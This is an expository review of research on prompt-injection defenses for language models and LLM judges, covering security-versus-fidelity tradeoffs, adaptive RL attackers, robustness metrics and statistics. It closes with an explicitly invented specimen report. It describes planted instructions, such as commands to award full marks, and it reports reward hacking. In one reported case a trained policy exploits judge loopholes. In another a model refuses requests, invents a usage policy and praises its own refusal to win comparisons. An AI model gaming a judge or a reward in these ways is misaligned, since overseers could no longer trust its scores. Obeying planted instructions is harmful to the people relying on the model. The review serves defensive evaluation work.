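### Reading the attacker's text or skipping it

An attack success rate can't show whether a defended model read the attacker's text or skipped it, because the attack fails either way. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,168 instances that separates the two. In one instance, the task is to list all the universities a document mentions, and the attacker has planted a sentence in the document asking which state Stanford University is in. A model that obeys the sentence answers "California." A model that treats it as part of the document adds Stanford to the list, and a model that skips it leaves Stanford out.

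Hermon and colleagues call these outcomes executed, processed and ignored. In each of the benchmark's four tasks (listing, counting, translating and editing), skipping the planted sentence makes the output wrong. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B with three of the defenses they tested. SecAlign uses the same kind of preference training as Meta-SecAlign. DefensiveTokens adds a few specially trained tokens before the input, and ASIDE changes how the model represents untrusted text internally.

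| | Executed | Ignored | Processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 49.1% | 7.7% | 50.2% |
| SecAlign | 0.7% | 26.1% | 67.0% |
| DefensiveTokens | 1.9% | 53.7% | 37.7% |
| ASIDE | 5.7% | 24.7% | 39.6% |

SecAlign and DefensiveTokens do almost equally well at stopping the model from executing planted instructions, but they differ in how often the model then ignores the planted sentence. SecAlign raised the share of planted sentences that the model processed correctly by 16.8 points, while DefensiveTokens lowered it by 12.5 points and raised the share that the model ignored by 46.0 points. Of the planted sentences that the undefended model had obeyed, the model processed 54.0 percent correctly and ignored 36.6 percent with SecAlign, compared with 26.8 percent and 60.3 percent with DefensiveTokens. Even with SecAlign, the model ignored planted sentences more than three times as often as it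 did without a defense.

Rows in the table don't add up to 100 percent, because a model can both process and obey a sentence, and some outputs match neither the processed nor the ignored answer. The study's main fidelity score is the share of outputs that did *not* ignore the sentence, so outputs that match neither answer count as faithful. ASIDE scores 75.3 percent and SecAlign 73.9, although the model with ASIDE processed far fewer sentences correctly. About 36 percent of its outputs matched neither answer, so the processed column is a better guide to fidelity.

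None of the 48 combinations of model, defense and reasoning setting scored high on both security and fidelity. Undefended Llama 3.3 70B had the highest fidelity, at 96.5 percent, but followed more than half of the planted sentences. More reasoning improved security but not fidelity. At the highest of three reasoning levels, models followed planted sentences 12.6 points less often on average, and fidelity fell by 0.9 points.

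### What ignoring text means for grading

None of the four tasks is grading, where the distinction may matter even more. A judge that skips part of a submission grades a different text from the one submitted. This harms honest authors whose essays quote a command or whose texts consist largely of instructions, such as recipes, user manuals and answers to "how do I" questions.

Skipping instructions can also make a judge too lenient. A human examiner who found a command to award full marks in an essay would at least treat it as irrelevant and would probably report it. If the judge skips the command, the student faces no penalty for a failed attempt. The problem could be worse for judges that check whether a chatbot gave a harmful answer. Such an answer is often a list of instructions, so a judge that skips instructions might miss the harmful part.

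Some evidence suggests that defense training makes models worse at reporting attacks. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, gave models emails containing 4,300 instructions that people had written for an earlier attack contest. The models had to summarize each email and flag suspicious content. Neither Llama 3.3 70B nor a version with SecAlign training obeyed any of the instructions, but the undefended model flagged 89.8 percent of them and the defended one only 54.6 percent. *The Autonomy Tax* also found a drop on 289 attack texts. Undefended models detected 82.7 percent, while the defended ones let 62 to 73 percent through.

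Hermon and colleagues' design would also work for judges. A tester could take a sound essay and add a sentence that is worded as an instruction and contains a factual error. A judge that followed the instruction would raise the score, one that graded the sentence as part of the essay would lower it, and one that ignored the sentence would leave the score unchanged.

### Shortcuts that models learn from training attacks

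A model learns to recognize attacks only from examples, and any feature that separates the attacks from the clean texts will reduce its training error, even if that feature is unrelated to an attacker's aims. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looked for three such shortcuts in Llama 3 and Mistral models trained with StruQ or SecAlign, and in five separate detectors.

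Training examples usually put the attack at the end of the input, so a model may learn to treat whatever comes last as an attack. Li, Yu and colleagues put two harmless multiple-choice questions in one prompt and counted a question as refused if they found no answer to it in the output. On questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the defended models refused the first question at most 6 percent of the time and the second 34 to 90 percent of the time.

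The Llama figures in that range, 34 and 90 percent, are weak evidence about shortcuts because the Llama prompt placed the second question in the field for untrusted data, where both defenses train the model not to follow instructions. The Mistral prompt placed both questions in the trusted field, where a defended model should answer them. Defended Mistral still refused the second question 62 percent of the time with StruQ and 90 percent with SecAlign. Another test put five questions in one prompt and compared undefended Mistral with its StruQ version. The undefended model answered about equally often at every position, while the StruQ version answered much less often from the second question on.

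If a defended judge had the same habit, its comparisons between two responses would be less reliable, because it might give less weight to the response it read second or miss that response's best points. Running each comparison in both orders would expose this, but none of these studies did so with a defended judge.

Li, Yu and colleagues tested how trigger words affect models' yes/no judgments of whether a text is an injected instruction. They compared 113 harmless prompts, each containing three words common in attacks, with several thousand ordinary safe prompts. The detector ProtectAI v2 flagged 53.9 percent of the prompts with trigger words and 13.8 percent of the ordinary ones. LakeraGuard flagged 58.5 and 9.1 percent.

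The paper concludes that a single trigger word can raise false alarms by up to 50 percent, but each prompt had three such words, and the two sets of prompts differ in other ways. A better test in the same paper was to remove the trigger words from the 113 prompts and rerun the detectors. ProtectAI's false alarms dropped by 30 points, which is strong evidence that it relies on the words as a shortcut, but LakeraGuard's dropped by only 11. Most of LakeraGuard's false alarms must have had another cause, perhaps the subject matter.

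In the same test, StruQ raised the share of ordinary safe prompts that Mistral labeled as attacks from 0.9 to 11.0 percent, but lowered it for Llama from 2.2 to 0.7 percent. The same defense can make one model stricter and another more lenient, so a developer can't rely on a clean test of a different judge.

The evidence for the remaining shortcut, distrust of unfamiliar topics, is weak. Li, Yu and colleagues report that Llama's average accuracy on three sets of academic questions fell from 31.6 percent to 12.8 percent with StruQ and 22.4 percent with SecAlign. Mistral's fell from 23.3 percent to 12.1 percent with StruQ and 10.1 percent with SecAlign. They say the models answered each question on its own. But three of the four averages with a defense match those from the test with two questions per prompt, so the position effect may again explain most of the drop. They also didn't compare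 familiar with unfamiliar topics, which would have tested this shortcut directly.

### Seven defenses against a trained attacker

A defense can appear to avoid the trade-off simply because the attack was weak. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) show this in *PISmith*, where they train an attacking model with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. A strong defense blocks nearly every attempt, so ordinary GRPO has little to reinforce, and the attacker soon settles on a narrow set of texts that don't work. PISmith therefore rewards variety when the attacker's texts become too similar, most strongly while successes are rare, and gives those rare successes up to five times their usual weight.

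With these changes, PISmith succeeded on 87 percent of single tries against Meta-SecAlign-8B, compared with 5 percent for an attacker trained with ordinary GRPO. Both figures are averages over 13 benchmarks.

Yin and colleagues then tested seven defenses on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, using 13 benchmarks that cover tasks such as question answering, summarization and code completion. Utility is the model's score on these benchmarks without an attack. The fixed attack template combines several well-known tricks.

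| Defense | Utility | Fixed template | PISmith, one try | PISmith, ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 85% | 92% | 100% |
| Sandwich | 74% | 76% | 91% | 99% |
| Warning in the prompt | 73% | 83% | 92% | 99% |
| PromptArmor | 74% | 58% | 92% | 100% |
| PIGuard | 72% | 22% | 82% | 92% |
| PromptGuard | 66% | 25% | 89% | 96% |
| DataFilter | 63% | 22% | 49% | 71% |
| DataSentinel | 55% | 12% | 52% | 63% |

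PIGuard seemed to avoid the trade-off only when tested with the fixed template, where it cut attack success from 85 to 22 percent and lost two points of utility. The trained attacker succeeded against it 82 percent of the time on the first try. DataFilter, which removes suspicious passages from the text, and the detector DataSentinel resisted attacks best but had the lowest utility. None of the seven defenses combined high utility with low attack success.

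Yin and colleagues' explanation of the pattern, that the more aggressive defenses block clean and hostile text indiscriminately, seems only partly true. In their tests, DataSentinel kept about 74 percent of the undefended model's utility. If it had blocked a random quarter of all inputs, single-try attack success would have fallen from 92 to about 68 percent, but it fell to 52. DataFilter also did better than random blocking would have, so both defenses recognize some attacks. PromptGuard did worse than random blocking, losing about a tenth of the model's utility while lowering attack success by only 3 points.

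The benchmarks don't include judging another text, and how much a defense lowers utility depends heavily on the task. PIGuard lowered utility by two points on these benchmarks, but in tests by Nasr and colleagues it nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks that an agent completed. A developer couldn't estimate from either figure how many honest essays PIGuard would block.

### A law or a fact about present defenses?

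Several papers prove or argue that no defense can be perfect, but this doesn't imply that better protection must reduce accuracy. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) shows that a model can't guarantee complete protection if it represents trusted instructions and untrusted text in the same way and nothing enforces a separation between them. A judge that resisted 99.9 percent of attacks with no loss of accuracy would be consistent with that result.

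*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) comes closer to showing a trade-off. It proves that a defense that rewrites prompts before they reach the model can't have all three of these properties: leaving safe prompts unchanged, rewriting similar prompts in similar ways, and making every output safe. In a series of prompts that changes gradually from safe to unsafe, the defense leaves all the safe ones unchanged. Because it treats similar prompts similarly, it must also leave the prompt exactly on the boundary unchanged. If the danger rises quickly enough beyond that point, the defense can't change the next prompts enough to make them all safe.

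The theorem doesn't show how many prompts stay unsafe or how much accuracy a defense would have to give up to fix them. It also doesn't cover systems that can reject an input, so it doesn't apply to a judge with a detector in front. Since real text changes in separate steps, the proof uses smooth functions fitted to a model's observed behavior. The unsafe points on those functions need not correspond to any text someone could write.

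Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian make an informal argument that applies more directly to judges. Suppose someone writes in an email that a department head has approved a refund. The email reads the same whether or not the claim is true. A model that accepts such claims will sometimes fall for an attack, but rejecting them means sometimes refusing a legitimate refund. A judge faces the same problem when a programmer submits code with a note saying that it passed every test. If the judge can see only the text, no amount of training will enable it to tell whether the note is true.

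In such cases the best choice depends on the costs. Hermon and colleagues consider a system that must either keep a suspicious passage or drop it. If α is the probability that the passage is an attack, the system should drop it when

$$\alpha > \frac{C_{\mathrm{fid}}}{C_{\mathrm{fid}} + C_{\mathrm{sec}}}$$

where *C*_fid is the cost of dropping an honest passage and *C*_sec is the cost of letting an attack through. If a successful attack is nine times as costly as a dropped passage, the system should drop anything with more than a 10 percent chance of being an attack. If the costs are the other way round, the threshold is 90 percent. A judge that supplies rewards in training and a judge that grades exams could therefore need different settings, even with the same model and the same submission.

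But this kind of trade-off arises only when the system can't tell the two cases apart or has no better option than keeping or dropping the passage. A developer can often supply more evidence, for instance by running the programmer's tests. A judge can also read a passage as part of the submission without obeying it, an option the formula leaves out.

The definition of an attack gives another reason to doubt that judges must always trade clean agreement for robustness. An attack has to raise the verdict without raising the human rating, so a judge that matched careful human ratings on every text, including altered ones, would have perfect clean agreement and be impossible to attack. The two goals conflict only when a defense worsens verdicts on clean inputs to improve them on attacks. Present defenses often do this, but these proofs don't show that every defense must.

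One experiment by Hermon and colleagues supports that view. They further trained a SecAlign-trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer processing a planted sentence over ignoring it, and ignoring it over obeying it. They used 754 examples from the listing, counting and translation tasks and held out the editing task. On editing, the share of planted sentences that the model ignored fell from 53.5 to 16.8 percent, while the share it processed rose from 43.2 to 80.6 percent. The share it obeyed fell from 1.1 to 0.7 percent. So the model could process most of the sentences that SecAlign had taught it to ignore in that task, without obeying more of them. However, the experiment tested only one model, and the planted sentences were fixed in advance.

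SecPO kept its utility while resisting adaptive searches, which is stronger evidence because the attackers could respond to the defense. OpenAI has reported a similar result for a commercial model. According to Yin and colleagues, the company trained an attacking model called GPT-Red alongside a group of defending models, and rewarded the defenders both for resisting attacks and for completing their original tasks. It then used GPT-Red in training GPT-5.6, which failed several times less often than its predecessor on OpenAI's hardest test of direct prompt injection, with no measurable loss of general ability.

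Among judges, the best candidates are the ones that Li, Wu and Liu hardened using strings they had found by search. These judges still accepted nearly all correct answers, but those answers were close copies of the reference, so even a much stricter judge would probably accept them.

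## Reporting robustness and agreement together

Many defenses lower attack success but also reduce agreement with human labels on clean inputs. If a report averages robustness and agreement to give readers a single score for choosing a defense, a judge with no defense can rank above every defense tested.

Li and colleagues publish an average of this kind for the eight defenses in RobustJudge. They call it BDR, and lower is better:

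$$\mathrm{BDR} = \frac{\text{remaining attack success} + (100 - \text{benign utility})}{2}$$

The LLM detector has the lowest BDR of the defenses, (27.33 + 33.33)/2 = 30.33, and Li and colleagues conclude that it has the best overall balance. They give no BDR for the undefended judge, but their table shows that attacks on it succeeded 59.73 percent of the time. A judge without a defense loses no utility, so its BDR is 59.73/2 = 29.87, which makes using no defense better by this measure than using any of the defenses.

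The rest of the ranking is odd too. Delimiters have the second-lowest BDR of the eight defenses, at 33.85, although attacks succeeded slightly more often with them than without. Retokenization stopped the most attacks but ranks last, with a BDR of 43.56.

Having no defense may be best for some judges, but BDR can't show this. The detector's BDR had a standard deviation of 11.7 points across the six translation directions, so a gap of half a point is too small to be meaningful. The equal weights are also arbitrary, and raising the weight on attack success from 50 to 51 percent puts the detector ahead of the undefended judge.

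An average also hides which of the two results was bad. Jia and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had trained to put the developer's instructions first. It scored 0.71 on their seven language tasks without an attack, which suggests that the model works well. Under a fixed attack template, it did the attacker's tasks almost as well, scoring 0.68.

### Robust accuracy

Researchers who study image classifiers report accuracy and robustness together. The leaderboard *RobustBench* (2020) lists each model's accuracy on ordinary images (clean accuracy) next to its accuracy under a standard set of attacks, with another column for the strongest known attack. Nearly every model on such a leaderboard has a defense, so readers often can't see how much a particular defense lowered clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) looks up the clean accuracy of undefended models with the same architecture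 for comparison.

If a single figure has to accompany the two columns, robust accuracy is a better choice than BDR. It is the share of items that the judge gets right both before the attack and under the worst attack found:

$$\mathrm{RA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[v_i = h_i]\;\min_{a \in T}\mathbf{1}[v_i^{a} = h_i]$$

Here *h* is the human label, *v* is the verdict on the clean input, *vᵃ* is the verdict under attack *a*, and *T* is the set of attacks tried. Unlike the flip rate, robust accuracy also counts the errors the judge makes without an attack.

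It still needs care when most responses are bad. In the earlier example, humans approved 20 of 100 responses. On clean inputs, the undefended judge approved 15 good responses and 8 bad ones, and the defended judge approved 8 good responses and 1 bad one. Suppose attacks then make the undefended judge approve 48 of the bad responses it had rejected, and the defended judge 20, without changing either judge's verdicts on good responses.

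| Judge | Good responses approved | Bad responses rejected under attack | Robust accuracy | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 15 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 39% | 52.5% |
| Defended | 8 of 20 | 59 of 80 | 67% | 56.9% |
| Rejects everything | 0 of 20 | 80 of 80 | 80% | 50.0% |

The useless judge has the highest robust accuracy. Averaging the rates for good and bad responses removes that advantage and shows how little this defense achieves overall. But the average doesn't show that the defended judge rejects 12 of the 20 good responses, so it can only supplement the separate rates.

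### The attack share at which a defense pays

Whether a defense is worth its cost depends on how many submissions are attacks. If that share is *p*, the judge's expected error is

$$E(p) = (1-p)\,e_{\mathrm{clean}} + p\,e_{\mathrm{attack}}$$

where the two *e* terms are its error rates on clean and attacked inputs. Suppose a defense raises the clean error by a loss *L* and lowers the error under attack by a gain *G*. It reduces the expected error when

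$$p > \frac{L}{L+G}$$

Suppose a defense loses 9 points on clean inputs. If it gains 60 points against fixed attacks, it lowers the judge's expected error when attacks make up more than 9/69 of submissions, or 13 percent. If it gains only 10 points against adaptive attacks, the break-even share is 9/19, or 47 percent. A developer who tested only fixed attacks and expected 20 percent of submissions to be attacks would adopt this defense. If those attackers adapted, the judge's expected error would be about 5 points higher than without the defense.

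Many real attackers will not adapt to the defense, so the true gain usually lies between the gains against non-adaptive and adaptive attacks. If one attack in five is adaptive, the average gain is 50 points and the break-even share is 15 percent.

If we treat lost utility as clean error, BDR is the formula's expected error at *p* = 0.5, so it fits a judge for which half of the submissions are attacks. Under the same assumption, the LLM detector in RobustJudge lowers expected error only when attacks make up more than 51 percent of submissions. This threshold is 61 to 64 percent for retokenization and the two perplexity filters, and 71 percent for StruQ. Delimiters, the sandwich and the warning do not lower expected error at any attack share, because they did not reduce attack success. These thresholds are somewhat too high for defenses that only shift scores, since a small shift is not always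 an error.

The two kinds of error are rarely equally harmful. If a successful attack does *k* times as much harm as a wrong verdict on a clean input, the threshold becomes *L*/(*L* + *kG*). With *k* = 9, the defense that gains only 10 points against adaptive attacks reduces total harm once attacks make up more than 9 percent of inputs.

A tester should measure error under attack on the kind of responses attackers submit, which are mostly bad, and clean error on the ordinary mix of responses. Using one balanced test set for both would give the wrong break-even share for most judges.

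### When training changes the attack share

A fixed *p* may be suitable for a judge that grades exams for a term, but not for one that supplies rewards, because training makes a policy produce more of whatever the judge wrongly approves.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured this process. They trained a small math model with GRPO against seven judges and tracked 14 kinds of worthless response, such as a stray symbol or an unsupported claim to be correct. Before each run, they computed every pattern's exposure, the number of rewarded responses of that kind to expect per training step:

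$$\text{exposure} = N \times \text{share of responses with the pattern} \times \text{share the judge accepts}$$

In one run, the policy gave 256 responses per step. At the start, 2.1 percent of its responses followed a certain pattern, and the judge accepted 61 percent of those, so about 3.3 such responses were rewarded per step. By step 60, the share of test outputs that were wrong answers of this kind and accepted by the judge had risen by at least 5 percentage points. Once the policy learns such a pattern, it can end up using it in most of its responses, and a break-even calculation based on the initial 2 percent would then be badly wrong.

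In 12 main runs where the policy exploited the judge, the pattern it exploited first always had the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest acceptance rate in only 6 of the 12, so a list of attack success rates would have been a poor guide to which pattern the policy would exploit first.

Clean accuracy did not predict robustness either. One judge was 97.9 percent accurate on the policy's ordinary answers, averaged across correct and incorrect ones, compared with 93.3 percent for its base model. But on hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the base model in one. The more accurate judge accepted two of the worthless patterns on 63 and 61 percent of problems, while the base model accepted them on 13 and 37 percent.

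Blocking a single pattern helped very little. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject the pattern that had previously won. The policy switched to another pattern, and exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later than before.

They had to plant the patterns in the policy's earlier training data because, without them, the policy did not exploit the judge within 300 steps. The experiment therefore shows which weakness a policy exploits once it produces several of these patterns, but not how often policies start producing them on their own. It also covers only one policy, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

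*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) had used the same pair of judges, placing each behind a rule-based checker so that it saw only the answers the rules had rejected. Fine-tuning raised the judge's average precision on these answers from 68 to 73 percent and its recall from 49 to 62 percent. But the policy trained with the fine-tuned judge averaged 55.6 percent on six math benchmarks at its best checkpoint, compared with 57.3 percent with the original judge and 55.0 percent with the rules alone. The rules almost never approved a wrong answer but rejected about 14 percent of right ones, so rejecting right answers also holds a policy back.

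Errors that a policy can't exploit seem to matter less. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B to write programs and corrupted its rewards. In their main experiment, they inverted the results for all responses to randomly chosen problems, choosing new problems each time. Inverting up to 20 percent of the problems lowered the final test score by about one point or less. When they instead inverted the results of individual responses 10 percent of the time, the peak score fell from 0.900 to 0.864 in two runs. A judge that a defense has made slightly noisier may therefore still train a policy well. But the errors in this experiment were random, whereas a defense that always rejects a certain style of good answer makes a consistent mistake that the policy can learn.

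The attack share on a benchmark can also change suddenly. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained Llama 3.1 8B against judges that reason before they give a score. The model learned to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and then praise its own refusal. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, it won about 90 percent of creative-writing comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash on the benchmark Arena-Hard and ranked above much stronger models. The benchmark's average attack share could stay low even if nearly all of one entrant's responses were attacks, and that entrant would be at the top of the rankings.

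### How certain the figures are

If a defense stops all 300 attacks in a test, the true success rate of the attacks is probably below 1 percent, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. That bound applies only to attacks of the kind tested, and only if the trials are independent. Ten attack templates on each of 30 essays also make 300 trials, but if some essays resist every template, the number of essays matters more. If none of the 30 essays is broken, the true share of breakable essays could still be almost 10 percent.

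For other counts, the Wilson interval works well even when the rate is close to 0 or 100 percent:

$$\frac{\hat r + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat r(1-\hat r)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here *r̂* is the measured rate, *n* is the number of items, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. For 14 successes on 59 items, or 24 percent, the interval runs from 15 to 36 percent.

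Clean agreement needs a different calculation, because we want to know how much worse the defended judge is than the undefended one. Both judges should be tested on the same items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing models question by question, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains why with exam results. A 10-point gap between two students is stronger evidence that one is better if they answered the same questions, because neither can have had an easier exam.

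Suppose two judges see the same 500 clean items. The defended judge gets 30 items wrong that the undefended judge got right, and 15 right that the undefended judge got wrong. With *b* = 30 and *c* = 15, the loss and its standard error are

$$\frac{b-c}{n} = 3.0\%, \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = 1.33\%$$

The 95 percent interval is therefore a loss of about 0.4 to 5.6 points. If each judge had been tested on a separate set of 500, and they had been right on 85 and 82 percent, the interval would have run from a gain of 1.6 points to a loss of 7.6.

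This formula relies on a normal approximation, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that such intervals miss the true value too often with fewer than a few hundred items. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the test items, are another common choice. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) warns against them after comparing methods in simulations with fewer than 100 items. The Bonett–Price adjustment, a standard correction for paired differences, adds 1 to both *b* and *c* and 2 to *n*. In the example, it changes the interval only slightly, to 0.3–5.7 points.

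The developer should decide before the test how large a loss is acceptable. With a limit of 2 points, a defense passes if its whole interval lies below 2 and fails if the whole interval lies above. The interval from 0.4 to 5.6 contains 2, so the developer needs more labels. The two judges differ on 9 percent of items here, and at that rate it takes about 860 items to narrow the interval to 2 points on either side of the estimate.

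Finding "no significant loss" is a much weaker result, since a small enough test will find no significant loss from almost any defense. Plesner and colleagues are careful not to claim that 20 percent noise causes a loss of at most one point, because their interval allowed for a loss of 2.9 points.

Detectors are also hard to compare because each comes with its own threshold. On the multiple-choice questions that Jia and colleagues used, PromptGuard caught every fixed attack but flagged 84 percent of clean inputs, while Attention Tracker flagged no clean inputs but missed most attacks. Ranking the two by missed attacks would mostly reflect where their developers set the thresholds. Detectors can be compared fairly by setting each one to flag the same share of clean inputs, such as 1 percent, and then counting the attacks it misses.

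Developers have to choose the threshold, the wording of a warning and the training examples using different data from the data behind the final results. If a developer tries 20 wordings, each with a true accuracy of 80 percent, on separate sets of 100 responses, the best will score about 87 percent by luck alone. Arawjo observes that tools for building LLM judges rarely separate the data for tuning a judge from the data for validating it. An attack string used on every item also has to be chosen on separate data, but an attacker who searches afresh on each item doesn't need separate data, because the search is part of the attack.

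### A published example

In *Same Facts, Different Decision*, Wang, Chi and Jiang (2026) report fixed attacks, adaptive attacks and clean accuracy in one table. They studied Jev, a commercial model that returns only a probability, a choice or a score. Their attacker adds comments to a case and can query the model up to 100 times per item. The comments may argue for a wrong decision but can't add facts, so a correct decision should not change. Without a defense, the attack changed 75 of 216 correct decisions (34.7 percent, interval 28.7 to 41.3 percent).

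Wang, Chi and Jiang replayed those 75 successful attacks against each defense and then ran the search again with that defense in place. The table shows five defenses that read the comments. Datamarking replaces the spaces in a comment with a marker, and the rule filter discards comments that seem to reinterpret the question. The undefended model decided 219 of the 300 clean cases correctly.

| Defense | Replayed attacks blocked | Successes in a new search, without → with the defense | Clean cases correct |
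|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 41 of 75 | 20 → 14 of 59 | 220 of 300 |
| Delimiters | 43 of 75 | 20 → 14 of 59 | 214 of 300 |
| Datamarking | 37 of 75 | 21 → 16 of 60 | 215 of 300 |
| Sandwich | 31 of 75 | 21 → 13 of 59 | 219 of 300 |
| Rule filter | 49 of 75 | 21 → 8 of 60 | 219 of 300 |

The warning blocked 55 percent of the replayed attacks but reduced the successes of a new search by only 30 percent. The table can't show which of the four prompt defenses is best, because each left 13 to 16 successful attacks on about 60 items and the intervals overlap almost completely.

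A sixth defense, which sends uncertain answers to a human reviewer, blocked 48 of the replayed attacks. It would also have sent the reviewer 26 percent of the correct decisions on clean inputs. Wang and colleagues report that percentage instead of an accuracy so that readers can see the extra work.

The layout suits judges well, but the results may not carry over to them. The labels come from existing benchmarks, and the attacker writes comments about a case instead of writing the text being judged. The clean cases apparently had no comments attached, so the test would miss any harm a defense does to helpful comments. Wang and colleagues' own defense blocked all 75 replayed attacks by asking the model to decide again without the outside comments, but a judge can't leave out the attacker's text when the attacker wrote the whole submission.

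### A specimen report

The table below is an example of a full report, with an invented judge and invented numbers. The judge marks each short answer as correct (yes) or incorrect (no), and three people labeled every response. The clean set has 250 good and 250 bad responses, and the attacks use 300 other bad responses. An attack succeeds on an item if the judge approves the response on at least one permitted try, and a blocked response counts as a no throughout. The search tries the unaltered response and the 20 fixed templates first, so its count includes any successes from those tries. Brackets give 95 percent intervals.

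| | Undefended | Warning | LLM detector | Fine-tuned judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's access | Verdicts and probabilities | The same, plus the warning's text | The same, plus the detector's score | The same, plus the training method |
| Query budget per item | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Success of 20 fixed templates | 72% (67–77) | 45% (39–51) | 6% (4–9) | 4% (2–7) |
| Success of adaptive search | 92% (88–95) | 88% (84–91) | 62% (56–67) | 18% (14–23) |
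| Agreement with human labels | 91.0% | 90.8% | 90.2% | 88.8% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Loss of agreement, in points | – | 0.2 (−1.4 to 1.8) | 0.8 (−0.3 to 1.9) | 2.2 (−0.4 to 4.7) |
| Good responses approved | 90.0% (86–93) | 89.2% (85–92) | 88.0% (83–91) | 82.4% (77–87) |
| Bad responses approved, no attack | 8.0% | 7.6% | 7.6% | 4.8% |
| False alarms | – | – | 1.6% (0.8–3.1) | – |
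| Extra cost | – | A few words per prompt | One model call per response | One training run |
| Wrong answers accepted per 1,000 at the end of trial training, range of three runs | 410–720 | 390–700 | 180–450 | 21–52 |

Suppose the developer had set the acceptable loss at 2 points for a benchmark and 5 points for training rewards. The warning meets both limits but does little to stop an adaptive attacker, so it would be a poor choice for either use.

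For a benchmark, the detector is the better choice as long as most entrants are honest and people can check suspicious results. Its loss is within the limit, while the fine-tuned judge's could be as high as 4.7 points. The detector would send about 8 of every 500 clean responses to a reviewer. Adaptive attacks still succeed on 62 percent of items, so someone should read a sample of the responses from the highest-ranked entrants. If nobody can do that, then by the break-even formula, the fine-tuned judge is the better choice once adaptive attacks exceed about 3 percent of submissions.

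For training rewards, the developer should choose the fine-tuned judge. Nobody reads each response during training, and training will keep pushing the policy toward responses the judge wrongly approves. The trial runs show that the policy can still find many such responses when the detector is used. However, the fine-tuned judge rejects 17.6 percent of good responses, compared with 10 percent for the undefended judge. Before the full run, the developer should check whether the good responses it rejects share a feature, such as an unusual format, because the policy would learn to avoid that feature.
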